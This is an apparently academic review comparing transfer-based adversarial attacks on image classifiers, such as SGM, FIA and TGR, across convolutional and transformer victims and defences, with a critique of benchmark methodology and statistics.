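The benchmark has no MI-FGSM result from ViT, so we can't tell from it how much these methods add. Gao and colleagues report that baseline for four surrogates, with a smaller budget of 8. DeiT-B has nearly the same layers as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe, and CaiT-S/24 is a deeper transformer. The table averages their success rates over five transformer victims and four undefended convolutional ones, excluding the surrogate.

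| Surrogate | Transformers: MI-FGSM | PNA | TGR | Convolutional: MI-FGSM | PNA | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| DeiT-B | 73.3 | 68.4 | 83.5 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 47.2 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 80.3 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 43.1 |
| Visformer-S | 25.9 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 47.2 |

TGR improves on MI-FGSM in every column, by 5 to 25 points. PNA helps on transformer victims when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 or Visformer-S, but hurts when it is DeiT-B or CaiT-S/24. PNA also fools DeiT-B itself only 91.1% of the time and CaiT-S/24 only 82.3%, while MI-FGSM fools each more than 99% of the time. For these two models, the attention gradient that PNA discards seems to contain too much of what the attack needs.

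Wu, Tan and colleagues tested attacks using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. PNA fooled VGG-16 46.5% of the time, compared with 52.6% for MI-FGSM and 54.9% for TGR. PNA averaged about 2 points below MI-FGSM across six convolutional victims, but about 4 points above it across five transformers. PNA ignores how attention weights respond to the image, which may help mainly when the victim also uses attention.

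Wang, Mo and colleagues compared SGM with VDC and TGR on ViT-B. SGM added to PGD did slightly better than VDC on all ten victims, by less than a point each time. TGR was stronger than both, with 26.0% on VGG-16 against 21.0% for SGM and 20.1% for VDC. Adding SGM to TGR raised its rate on VGG-16 to 30.4% but on ConViT-B only from 26.7% to 27.2%. (TGR's 26.0% here and its 80.3% in the benchmark come from the same nominal budget, so only comparisons within one set of tests mean much.)

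Knowing the transformer's structure was not what helped an attacker most in these tests. SIA, which only transforms the image, reached 47.4% on VGG-16 and 51.2% on ConViT-B from the same ViT-B surrogate. SGM raised these figures to 56.7% and 61.3%.

The surrogate's training matters as well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, MI-FGSM's average success rate on the four transformer victims that both surrogates attacked was 75.4% with DeiT-B as the surrogate and 46.6% with ViT-B/16. On the convolutional victims, it was 34.9% with DeiT-B and 25.6% with ViT-B/16. The two surrogates have almost the same skip connections, attention layers and tokens, so structure can hardly explain a gap that large.

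## How far the gains carry to other victims

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, SGM improved on MI-FGSM against all seven undefended victims, with or without skip connections and with or without convolution. FIA improved on MI-FGSM against five of them and did slightly worse against the other two, both transformers. All three attacks generated their adversarial images on ResNet-50.

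| Victim | Skip connections? | Convolutional? | MI-FGSM (%) | Gain from SGM | Gain from FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | no | yes | 57.9 | +15.3 | +13.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | yes | yes | 53.4 | +22.3 | +12.4 |
| Inception-v3 | no | yes | 37.4 | +8.5 | +2.8 |
| ViT | yes | no | 14.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 |
| PiT | yes | mostly no | 22.5 | +11.0 | −2.6 |
| Visformer | yes | partly | 26.2 | +14.9 | +7.0 |
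| Swin | yes | no | 28.1 | +13.8 | +5.0 |

If SGM exploited something that only residual networks share, its gains should be largest on victims with skip connections. Comparing the average gains on victims with and without skip connections gives a rough test.

| Victims | Average gain from SGM | Average gain from FIA |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections (5) | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| Without skip connections (2) | 11.9 | 8.1 |
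| Convolutional (3) | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| With attention (4) | 11.0 | 1.9 |

SGM's gains depend little on whether the victim has skip connections. Victims with them have a slightly higher average gain, but only because of MobileNet-v2. Without it, their average falls to 11.0, below that of VGG-16 and Inception-v3, the two victims without skip connections. Those two also differ from each other by almost seven points.

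Whether a victim is convolutional predicts the gains better than whether it has skip connections, especially for FIA. FIA appears to do better against victims without skip connections only because four of the five victims that have them are transformers. Among the convolutional victims, it gained about as much on MobileNet-v2, which has skip connections, as on VGG-16, which doesn't.

### Points, percentages and odds

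SGM raised the success rate by 4.4 points on ViT and 15.3 points on VGG-16. MI-FGSM fooled ViT only 14.5% of the time, however, so the relative increase was 30% on ViT, compared with 26% on VGG-16. By this relative measure, all five victims with skip connections gained more (30% to 57%) than the two without (23% and 26%), so skip connections seem to matter.

That impression is mostly an artefact of the scale. VGG-16's success rate could rise by at most 73% before reaching 100%, while ViT's could rise almost sevenfold. Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare, because a rate near 0% or 100% is harder to move than one near 50%.

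The odds of success are a fairer measure. They are the success rate $s$ divided by the failure rate, and the effect of an attack is the factor by which it multiplies them:

$$\frac{s_{\mathrm{new}}/(1-s_{\mathrm{new}})}{s_{\mathrm{old}}/(1-s_{\mathrm{old}})}$$

In odds, a rise from 10% to 20% is as large as a rise from 80% to 90%. SGM doubled the odds on both VGG-16, a plain convolutional chain, and Visformer, a hybrid transformer. It multiplied them by 1.4 on both Inception-v3 and ViT, by 2.7 on MobileNet-v2, by 1.8 on Swin and by 1.7 on PiT. Among these victims, whether a model has skip connections or uses convolution doesn't predict well how much SGM helps.

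Measured in odds, FIA's gains are still larger on convolutional victims, except Inception-v3. The odds rose by a factor of 1.8 on VGG-16, 1.7 on MobileNet-v2, 1.4 on Visformer, 1.3 on Swin and 1.1 on Inception-v3. On ViT and PiT, they fell to about 0.85 of their former value.

### SGM on a second set of victims

Apart from the surrogate, the benchmark has only one convolutional victim with skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but they tested four such victims, along with three convolutional victims without skip connections and three transformers. They used 5,000 images and $\gamma=0.6$. The table shows success rates with momentum alone and with SGM added.

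| Victim | Skip connections? | Momentum (%) | With SGM (%) | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | no | 71.3 | 82.8 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| VGG19 | no | 70.8 | 81.0 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| Inception-v4 | no | 35.5 | 43.6 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | 78.4 | 87.5 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | yes | 73.7 | 82.7 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| SENet-154 | yes | 45.4 | 57.1 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
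| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 33.3 | 41.5 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| ConViT-B | yes | 10.4 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| TNT-S | yes | 29.6 | 38.6 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Visformer-S | yes | 24.4 | 35.1 | 10.7 | 1.7 |

The victim's design made almost no difference to SGM's gain in this comparison. SGM multiplied the odds of success by an average of 1.7 on convolutional networks without skip connections, 1.7 on those with them and 1.6 on transformers. The average gains in percentage points were 10.0, 9.5 and 8.5. The 2020 experiments gave similar results for convolutional victims, so MobileNet-v2's large gain in the benchmark is probably not due to its skip connections.

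Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 provide the clearest comparison. Both have similar Inception modules, but only Inception-ResNet-v2 has skip connections, and SGM gained 8.1 points on each.

The paper also reports results for SGM on top of plain PGD, where the relative gains look larger but the SGM success rates are probably too high. Adding SGM raises the success rate from 2.8% to 7.9% on ConViT-B, from 13.3% to 23.9% on TNT-S and from 8.8% to 22.1% on Visformer-S. The same row lists a success rate of 99.98% on ResNet-152, while another table in the paper gives 70.3% for the same attack, surrogate and victim. One would expect a rate of 99.98% on the surrogate itself, so the adversarial images for this row may well have been generated on ResNet-152.

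PI, another attack in the paper, provides a check. Without SGM, its results are within about 0.5 points of PGD's on all ten victims. With SGM, it reached 5.6% on ConViT-B, 19.9% on TNT-S and 16.0% on Visformer-S, which are probably closer to the true figures for PGD with SGM. By these figures, SGM doubles the success rate on ConViT-B, but that adds less than three points, and 94% of the attacks still fail.

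Targeted attacks show the same dependence on the starting point. The Logit attack directly raises the target label's score over 300 steps. Adding SGM increased its success rate most in percentage points on VGG-16, from 37.9% to 63.5%, compared with increases from 3.4% to 10.8% on ConViT-B and from 19.7% to 41.5% on Visformer-S.

With CFM, a stronger targeted attack that mixes features from clean images into those of the attacked image, the order reversed. SGM raised the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points on VGG-16, from 81.9%, and by 8.7 points on ConViT-B, from 23.5%. With both attacks, the odds of success rose by a larger factor on ConViT-B than on VGG-16. The evidence that SGM helps less against transformers therefore depends mostly on measuring gains in percentage points.

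### FIA against transformers

The losses in the benchmark, 1.9 points on ViT and 2.6 on PiT, are close to what chance could produce with 1,000 images. It is harder to explain why FIA gained 13 points on VGG-16 but none on ViT or PiT.

Luo and colleagues attacked five transformers with Inception-v3 as the source model, and FIA more than doubled MI-FGSM's success rate on every one, so FIA does not always fail against transformers.

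| Victim | MI-FGSM | FIA | RPA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiT-B | 17.0 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| CaiT-S | 13.9 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| DeiT-B | 13.0 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Visformer-S | 20.1 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Swin-T | 20.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 59.0 |

FIA's average gain was 25 points on these transformers, about two-thirds of its 38-point gain on the four undefended convolutional victims in the same tests. It multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 3.7 on the transformers and 5.5 on the convolutional networks.

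Differences in the surrogate and the masks might explain why PiT gained 20 points here and lost 2.6 in the benchmark. Luo and colleagues lowered the drop probability of FIA's masks from 0.3 to 0.1 for transformers. The benchmark can't do this because it tests one set of images on every victim. Running FIA from ResNet-50 at both drop probabilities would show how much the masks matter.

RPA differs from FIA only in its masks, and its results provide some evidence that the masks matter a lot. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the source model, RPA reached 35.9% on ViT and 47.5% on PiT, 23 and 28 points above FIA. ResNet-50's middle-layer features can evidently support an attack on transformers, but FIA seems to have weighted them poorly. With Inception-v3 as the source, RPA beat FIA on transformers by only 1 to 3 points, perhaps because milder masks had already improved FIA.

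NAA, which averages gradients over darkened copies of the image instead of masked ones, is better suited to transformer victims than to convolutional ones. From Inception-v3, it beat FIA by an average of 4.5 points on the five transformers and by less than 1 point on the four convolutional networks. In the benchmark, it was 9.6 points worse than FIA on VGG-16 but 6.9 points better on ViT and 9.7 points better on PiT. The best weights against VGG-16 are not the best against a transformer, so an attacker who tunes on convolutional networks could easily choose the wrong attack for a transformer.

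Wang, Mo and colleagues also report results for FIA from ResNet-50, and these look better than the benchmark's. FIA raised the success rate with momentum from 10.4% to 14.6% on ConViT-B, from 29.6% to 34.6% on TNT-S and from 24.4% to 34.0% on Visformer-S. But their NAA results are within about 0.3 points of their FIA results on all ten victims. The two attacks weight features differently and shouldn't agree so closely, so both sets of results may come from the same attack. If that attack was NAA, the results fit the benchmark, where NAA gained 5.0 points over MI-FGSM on ViT and 7.1 on PiT.

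RPA's results in the same paper look more like FIA's in the benchmark. RPA gained 13.8 points over momentum on VGG-16, but only 5.3 on Visformer-S and 2.7 on TNT-S, and it lost 0.4 on ConViT-B. RPA did much better against transformers in the benchmark, which used the same surrogate. The success of these attacks therefore depends on settings as well as on the victim's architecture.

SGM and feature-level attacks work well together on transformers. Adding SGM to the attack labelled FIA raised its success rate by 9.0 points on ConViT-B (to 23.6%), 14.5 on TNT-S (to 49.1%) and 13.9 on Visformer-S (to 48.0%). The average gain was 12.5 points, compared with 10.9 on the seven convolutional victims.

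The largest improvements came from using MFAA, the feature attack that combines gradients from several layers, to attack the convolutional surrogates ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3 jointly. Adding SGM with $\gamma=0.8$ raised MFAA's success rate from 42.3% to 77.3% on TNT-S, from 34.5% to 68.0% on Visformer-S and from 10.5% to 30.9% on ConViT-B. FIA and SGM did not interfere in these tests, as expected, since they change different parts of the gradient calculation.

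### Are convolutional surrogates the limit?

The low success rates of SGM and FIA against ViT could mean that images made on a convolutional network don't transfer well to transformers, whatever the attack. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (2025) describes transfer from convolutional networks to transformers and MLPs as largely ineffective. Its attack rearranges values within some of the surrogate's feature maps to disturb the local spatial order that convolution relies on.

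The 2026 benchmark shows that much stronger transfer is possible from the same ResNet-50. The table lists success rates in per cent.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| SGM | 73.2 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 33.5 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| RPA | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
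| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 64.9 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |

BFA is the most informative comparison for FIA because it builds on FIA's loss. By changing FIA's weights and loss, it raises the success rate on ViT from 12.6% to 52.7%. Corrupting the middle layer of a convolutional network can therefore work well against a transformer that shares almost none of its structure.

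OPS transfers much better without attacking features or exploiting skip connections. It computes gradients under many transformations and random perturbations, then combines them. The resulting image has to fool ResNet-50 under many conditions, which evidently makes it fool other networks too. OPS takes more computation than SGM, which needs only one gradient per step. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) treats OPS as the state of the art and improves it by changing how the step size shrinks during the attack.

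P2FA, DRA and OPS have success rates within two points of each other on VGG-16, but their rates on ViT range from 43.7% to 90.6%. A success rate near 100% on a convolutional victim is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack transfers to transformers.

Adding more convolutional surrogates helps less than improving the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 at once with the basic ensemble method and reached a 32.2% success rate on ViT. That is more than double MI-FGSM's rate from ResNet-50 alone, but BFA, using one surrogate, beat the ensemble by 20 points.

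Using a transformer as the surrogate isn't necessarily better. On PiT, Visformer and Swin, BFA from a ResNet-50 surrogate beat TGR from a ViT surrogate by 7 to 17 points.

The surrogate's training also affects transfer between architectures. With its fine-tuned ResNet-50, DRA fooled ViT 75.3% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones, both from convolutional networks to transformers and vice versa. Training doesn't change ResNet-50's architecture, so its convolutions can't be what holds back attacks on transformers.

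*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) suggests that many older attacks transfer poorly because they follow pixel gradients or the feature hierarchies of convolutional networks, and so overfit to one kind of architecture. Its own attack uses the latent space of a generative model. With ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates, it outperformed earlier attacks by the widest margins on transformer victims. With VGG-16, its success rate averaged 98.4% over all victims.

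This explanation fits FIA better than SGM, whose gains were about as large on transformers when measured by odds. It doesn't fit BFA or P2FA, which also attack a convolutional feature hierarchy but still do well on Swin and Visformer.

ViT is the hardest victim to fool for every attack in the table. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found a similar order in targeted attacks, with ViT-B and PiT-B much more resistant than Visformer, but did not establish why. Visformer may be easier to fool because its early stages are convolutional. Swin, which uses attention within local windows, is almost as easy to fool in the benchmark, so local processing in general may matter more than convolution itself.

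### Defended victims

SGM and FIA add little against the benchmark's five defences. The success rates below are in per cent.

| Defence | FGSM | MI-FGSM | SGM | FIA | BFA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.0 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| HGD | 8.8 | 17.9 | 25.3 | 19.2 | 78.0 | 98.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 69.4 |
| NRP | 53.1 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 79.7 | 92.5 |
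| DiffPure | 15.8 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 26.0 | 88.9 |

Most attacks have similar success rates against the adversarially trained model. Single-step FGSM gets 40.0% and SGM 41.3%, although SGM is far stronger on ordinary networks. Most of these "successes" are probably images that the model misclassifies without any attack, since the benchmark's formula counts those too. If so, SGM and FIA almost never fool this model. Other attacks can still fool it, with OPS reaching 60.9% and DRA 70.8%.

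SGM gained 7.4 points against HGD and 5.8 against NRP. FIA gained 1.3 points against HGD and nothing against NRP. Both defences clean the image and then pass it to an ordinary classifier, so any perturbation that remains can still transfer.

FIA was more effective against simpler defences in tests by Luo and colleagues, which used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. It raised the success rate from 29.6% to 68.0% against JPEG compression, and from 23.4% to 41.9% against a defence that reduces the image's colour depth. The gain was less than 4 percentage points against randomised smoothing and only 0.3 against NRP.

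SAFER was stronger than FIA against all eight defences in those tests, reaching 24.1% against HGD compared with FIA's 10.5%. Better feature weights therefore help against defences as well as transformers. But a gain on an undefended network does not guarantee a gain on a defended one, and the size of the gain varies greatly between defences.

### Do different architectures share features?

FIA takes for granted that networks trained on similar images respond to similar features. Luo and colleagues state this as the motivation for feature-level attacks in general. For convolutional networks and transformers, the best direct comparison comes from Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*

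They couldn't match activations one by one, because networks of different designs spread features across their activations in different ways. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers relate a set of images to each other. For each layer, a matrix records how similar every pair of images is according to that layer's activations. With $K$ and $L$ as the two matrices, the score is

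$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC measures how closely the entries of two such matrices vary together, after centring. Two layers get a score near 1 if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both, even if the layers have different numbers of activations.

The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. ViT's highest layers were unlike any part of the ResNet. A transformer therefore forms features like those of convolutional networks early on, but its later processing has no close counterpart in them.

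FIA attacks a layer well within the lower half of ResNet-152, so the closest match in a twelve-layer ViT would be somewhere in the first three layers. The premise that models share features is therefore plausible for at least some of the features at the attacked layer.

Attention limits the overlap because some heads in ViT's lowest layers draw on the whole image, while others mostly combine nearby patches. Raghu and colleagues compared groups of these heads with the ResNet's lower layers and found that similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. If an attack damages only local features, a global head may still pass useful information to the rest of the network. This could help explain why ViT is harder to fool than Swin or Visformer, which process images more locally, but the study used only clean images.

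The amount of training data matters too. Large ViTs learned to use local attention in their lower layers when trained on 300 million images, but not when trained only on ImageNet. Two transformers with the same structure may therefore differ in how much they have in common with a ResNet, so an experiment that reports only the victim's architecture leaves out important information about its training data.

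Raghu and colleagues also compared how much the skip connection and the residual module contribute to each block's output, and found that the skip connection's share was much larger in ViT than in ResNet-50. Removing the skip connections from a middle block and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. Yet SGM improved transfer to ViT less than to any other victim in the benchmark, so relying heavily on skip connections does not make a network especially vulnerable to an attack that favours them.

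Even a perfect CKA score would not prove that an attack on one network's features works on another's. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with two networks that give exactly the same output for every image. The first computes features $\phi(x)$ and combines them with weights $w$. The second stores the same features in different coordinates, given by an invertible matrix $Q$:

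$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

Any change to the image's pixels affects both outputs equally. But adding a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the features changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$, which can be completely different. When $Q$ is a random rotation, the perturbation is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the typical size of its effect is only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of that on the first, where $H$ is the number of features. This is about 5% for 256 features. CKA doesn't change under rotation, so it would still be exactly 1 for the two sets of features.

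Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed, and optimised perturbations to make 20 images of one class look like another. Pixel perturbations transferred to the other networks. Perturbations added to a layer's activations fooled the networks they were made on but generally not the others, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. In models that take both images and text, however, attacks on internal representations did transfer when the two models' representations were closely aligned.

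This looks bad for FIA but doesn't directly apply to it. FIA uses features to decide which pixels to change, and the victim then computes its own features from the altered image. Gupta and colleagues' algebra even gives a reason to prefer FIA's loss to an unweighted feature distance. In their example, the gradient of the output with respect to the features is $w$ in the first network and $\tilde w$ in the second. An unmasked FIA would therefore have the same loss on either one, up to a constant factor:

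$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x^{adv})=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x^{adv})=w\cdot\phi(x^{adv})$$

FIA would make the same image on both networks, whatever $Q$ is. An attack that only maximises feature distance, like NRDM, would not, because

$$\big\|\tilde\phi(x^{adv})-\tilde\phi(x)\big\|_2=\big\|Q^{-1}\big(\phi(x^{adv})-\phi(x)\big)\big\|_2$$

depends on $Q$ unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. If the second network stores one feature at ten times the scale, the distance attack will concentrate on that feature, while FIA's weight for it becomes ten times smaller and cancels the change.

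This independence is only approximate in practice, because real networks compute different functions and the layers above the one FIA attacks are not linear. Still, it shows that FIA doesn't need the networks' representations to match.

The transfer results are the most direct evidence that convolutional networks and transformers have enough in common for a feature-level attack. Images made using BFA's weights on ResNet-50's features fooled ViT more than half the time and Swin more than 80% of the time. ResNet-50 and ViT must therefore share some useful features, and FIA probably failed against ViT from the same surrogate because its weights gave those features too little importance.

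## How reliable the measurements are

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FIA fooled ViT 12.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 61.8% on what looks like the same test. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so it must come from how the two teams set up their tests. Similar choices affect nearly every published number for SGM and FIA.

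### Three evaluations, three rankings

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. They used only the core technique of each attack and ran it long enough to converge. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger benchmark, TA-Bench, which covers more than 30 attacks and ten surrogates. Most of its attacks run for 100 steps on 5,000 images that every victim model classifies correctly.

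TA-Bench runs SGM and FIA on top of two attacks. One is plain I-FGSM. The other is a much stronger combination that adds noise to the image, resizes, pads and shifts it, drops half of the perturbation's patches at each step, and uses a form of momentum.

These are average success rates, in per cent, on undefended victims. The surrogate is always ResNet-50 and the budget is 16.

| Evaluation | Attack underneath | Steps | Victims | Without SGM or FIA | SGM | FIA |
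|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 benchmark | MI-FGSM | 10 | 7 | 34.3 | 47.2 | 39.4 |
| TA-Bench | I-FGSM | 100 | 9 | 23.0 | 50.5 | 55.6 |
| TA-Bench | strong combination | 100 | 9 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | PGD | until convergence | 4 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 86.2 |

SGM helps in every row, by 3 to 28 points. FIA ranges from 33 points above the baseline to 3 points below it. Which of the two attacks is better varies from row to row.

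FIA's poor result with the strong combination isn't limited to ResNet-50. Li and colleagues tested 15 further victims with a budget of 8. In those tests, FIA made the strong combination worse with nine of the ten surrogates and made no difference with the tenth, Inception-v3. SGM improved the combination by 2 to 17 points with all eight surrogates that have skip connections.

The strong combination probably already provides much of FIA's benefit, since random transformations also make an attack rely less on details specific to the surrogate. The layers that worked best for FIA fit this explanation. When FIA was added to I-FGSM, it worked best at the second of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks and the second of ViT-B's twelve layers, but with the strong combination it worked best at the last group and the last layer. An attack that late in the network is close to an ordinary attack on the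 correct class's logit, so the tuning had removed most of what makes FIA different. Whether the usual advice to attack a middle layer holds therefore depends on which attack FIA is added to.

The gap on ViT is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within ten steps and can then get worse, while most other attacks need more steps, so ten-step tests may favour the momentum baseline. But MI-FGSM itself fooled ViT 31.4% of the time in their tests and only 14.5% in the benchmark, and extra steps are unlikely to have caused that difference.

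Different pretrained weights are a more likely cause. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that the ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard software library, have changed and that the newer ones are more robust. Two teams that report results for "ResNet-50" may therefore have used different weights. The results for FIA on ViT disagree even relative to MI-FGSM. FIA's odds of success were 3.5 times those of MI-FGSM in one evaluation and 0.85 times in the other. The feature weights that FIA computes on ResNet-50 can evidently work well against ViT under some settings, but nobody has yet isolated which ones.

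### Tuning on the victims

Wang, Guo and colleagues tried a few middle layers on each surrogate and kept the one that gave the best results. They chose FIA's drop probability by attacking four victim models, all of which reappear in their main results. An attacker who never sees the victim's outputs can't do this, and wouldn't know whether to use a drop probability of 0.3, for an ordinary victim, or 0.1, for an adversarially trained one.

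This inflates the results only if the best settings vary from victim to victim. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that the drop probability and the number of masks had roughly the same effect across victims, except that ordinary and defended victims differed. The evidence for SGM is somewhat better, since its best $\gamma$ hardly depended on the victim.

TA-Bench is a more direct check. Li and colleagues chose FIA's layer and SGM's decay factor using 500 separate images and the nine victims in the table above, then attacked 15 further victims not used in the tuning. The average success rates below are for each method added to I-FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8.

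| Victims | I-FGSM | SGM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning (9) | 12.2 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| New (15) | 10.1 | 23.1 | 26.0 |

FIA's gain fell from 19.3 points on the old victims to 15.9 on the new ones, and SGM's fell from 15.2 to 13.1. The new victims were also harder to fool without either method, and the gains hardly changed when measured in odds. FIA multiplied the odds of fooling a victim by 3.3 on the old victims and 3.1 on the new ones, while SGM multiplied them by 2.7 on both. An attacker who tunes on a varied set of their own networks can therefore expect to keep most of the gain on new victims.

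This doesn't resolve the problem with the choice between 0.3 and 0.1. All 15 new victim models were undefended, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker guesses wrong about a defence.

### Unequal baselines

A new attack can look good because it was compared with weak ones. In the 2026 benchmark, variance tuning, a method that adjusts the gradient using its average over nearby images, has an average success rate of 52.7%. Two later gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reach only 36.3% and 39.9%, and AI-FGTM scores below MI-FGSM. Wang, Ge and colleagues take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the original papers. Similarly, ANA, a later method in the same category as SGM, averages 38.2%, practically the same as MI-FGSM and 8 points below SGM.

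When a comparison between attacks is unfair, the reason is often that one attack computes more gradients per step than the other. Many attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, which helps almost any attack. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for diverse input with one copy. With 20 copies, diverse input succeeded 76.5% of the time.

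Li and colleagues applied the same test to the interaction penalty by Wang, Ren and colleagues, which was part of the evidence that SGM works by weakening interactions between regions. Computing the penalty requires several gradients per step, each with random patches of the perturbation missing. A control attack with the same missing patches and the same number of gradients, but no penalty, transferred better than the attack with the penalty. Averaging the gradients may therefore have produced much of the improvement that Wang, Ren and colleagues attributed to weaker interactions.

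SGM needs only one gradient per step, so its comparisons with other attacks are largely free of unequal gradient counts. FIA computes 30 gradients before its first step, so it used 40 in the main 2021 experiments, while its rivals used 10. A fairer control would run the diverse input attack for ten steps, with four randomly transformed copies of the image per step, which also takes 40 gradients. Giving the rivals more steps instead would be a worse control, because extra steps can make an attack overfit to the source model.

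The 2026 benchmark gives every attack the same images and budget, and most attacks the same number of steps, but it does not equalise computation. Part of the lead that attacks such as OPS have over SGM therefore comes from using more computing time. The benchmark paper recommends that future papers report how much computation each attack uses.

### Sampling error

If an attack fools a share $s$ of $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

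$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With the benchmark's 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 2.2 points for MI-FGSM's 14.5% success rate on ViT and 2.1 points for FIA's 12.6%. If the two attacks had been tested on separate sets of images, the margin on the difference between them would be 3.0 points, which is larger than FIA's 1.9-point deficit.

Both attacks were tested on the same images, so only the images where one succeeded and the other failed matter to the comparison. This can make a real difference easier to detect. FIA fooled ViT on 19 fewer images than MI-FGSM, which would be significant at the 95% level if the attacks had different outcomes on fewer than about 94 images. That number can't be determined from the published totals, so the result is best read as showing no gain from FIA, not as evidence that FIA makes an attack worse.

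The same caution applies to FIA's loss of 2.6 points on PiT and its gain of 2.8 points on Inception-v3. SGM's gain of 4.4 points on ViT is larger than its margin of error of 3.3 points. On VGG-16, SGM's lead of 2 points over FIA is too small to rank them. With 5,000 images, as in TA-Bench and the tests by Zhao and colleagues, all these margins of error would be less than half as wide.

The benchmark has two undefended victims without skip connections, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and SGM's gain on one is almost seven points larger than on the other. An average over two networks that differ this much is weak evidence about non-residual networks in general, and testing more images would only make the measurement for each network more precise.

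*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) similarly criticizes earlier work for mostly testing transfer among convolutional networks. The paper reran 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, which changed the ranking of the attacks, and concluded that researchers often overestimate transferability. It also found no adversarial image that fooled all the models. Newer attacks make that last finding look dated. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled each of the seven undefended victims at least 90.6% of the time. Even if no image failed on more than one victim, about 75% of the images must have fooled all seven.

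### Images and visibility

The choice of images also matters, because the benchmark counts images that the victim model would misclassify without an attack as successes. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, ViT misclassified 5.3% of the clean images, although four other networks had classified all of them correctly. If ViT also misclassifies 5% of the benchmark's clean images, the attacks account for about 9.5 points of MI-FGSM's 14.5% success rate and 13.9 points of SGM's 18.9%. SGM's relative gain over MI-FGSM would then be 46% instead of 30%.

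TA-Bench avoids this by keeping only images that every victim classifies correctly. That introduces a smaller bias in the other direction, since images that 25 networks all get right are probably easier to classify than average and harder to attack.

Many studies also feed the altered image straight into the victim model. A deployed system usually resizes and crops the image first, which can damage the perturbation. When Li and colleagues added each victim's normal preprocessing, I-FGSM's average success rate fell from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that some researchers test images with decimal pixel values, although a real attacker has to save a file with whole-number values. They advise saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing.

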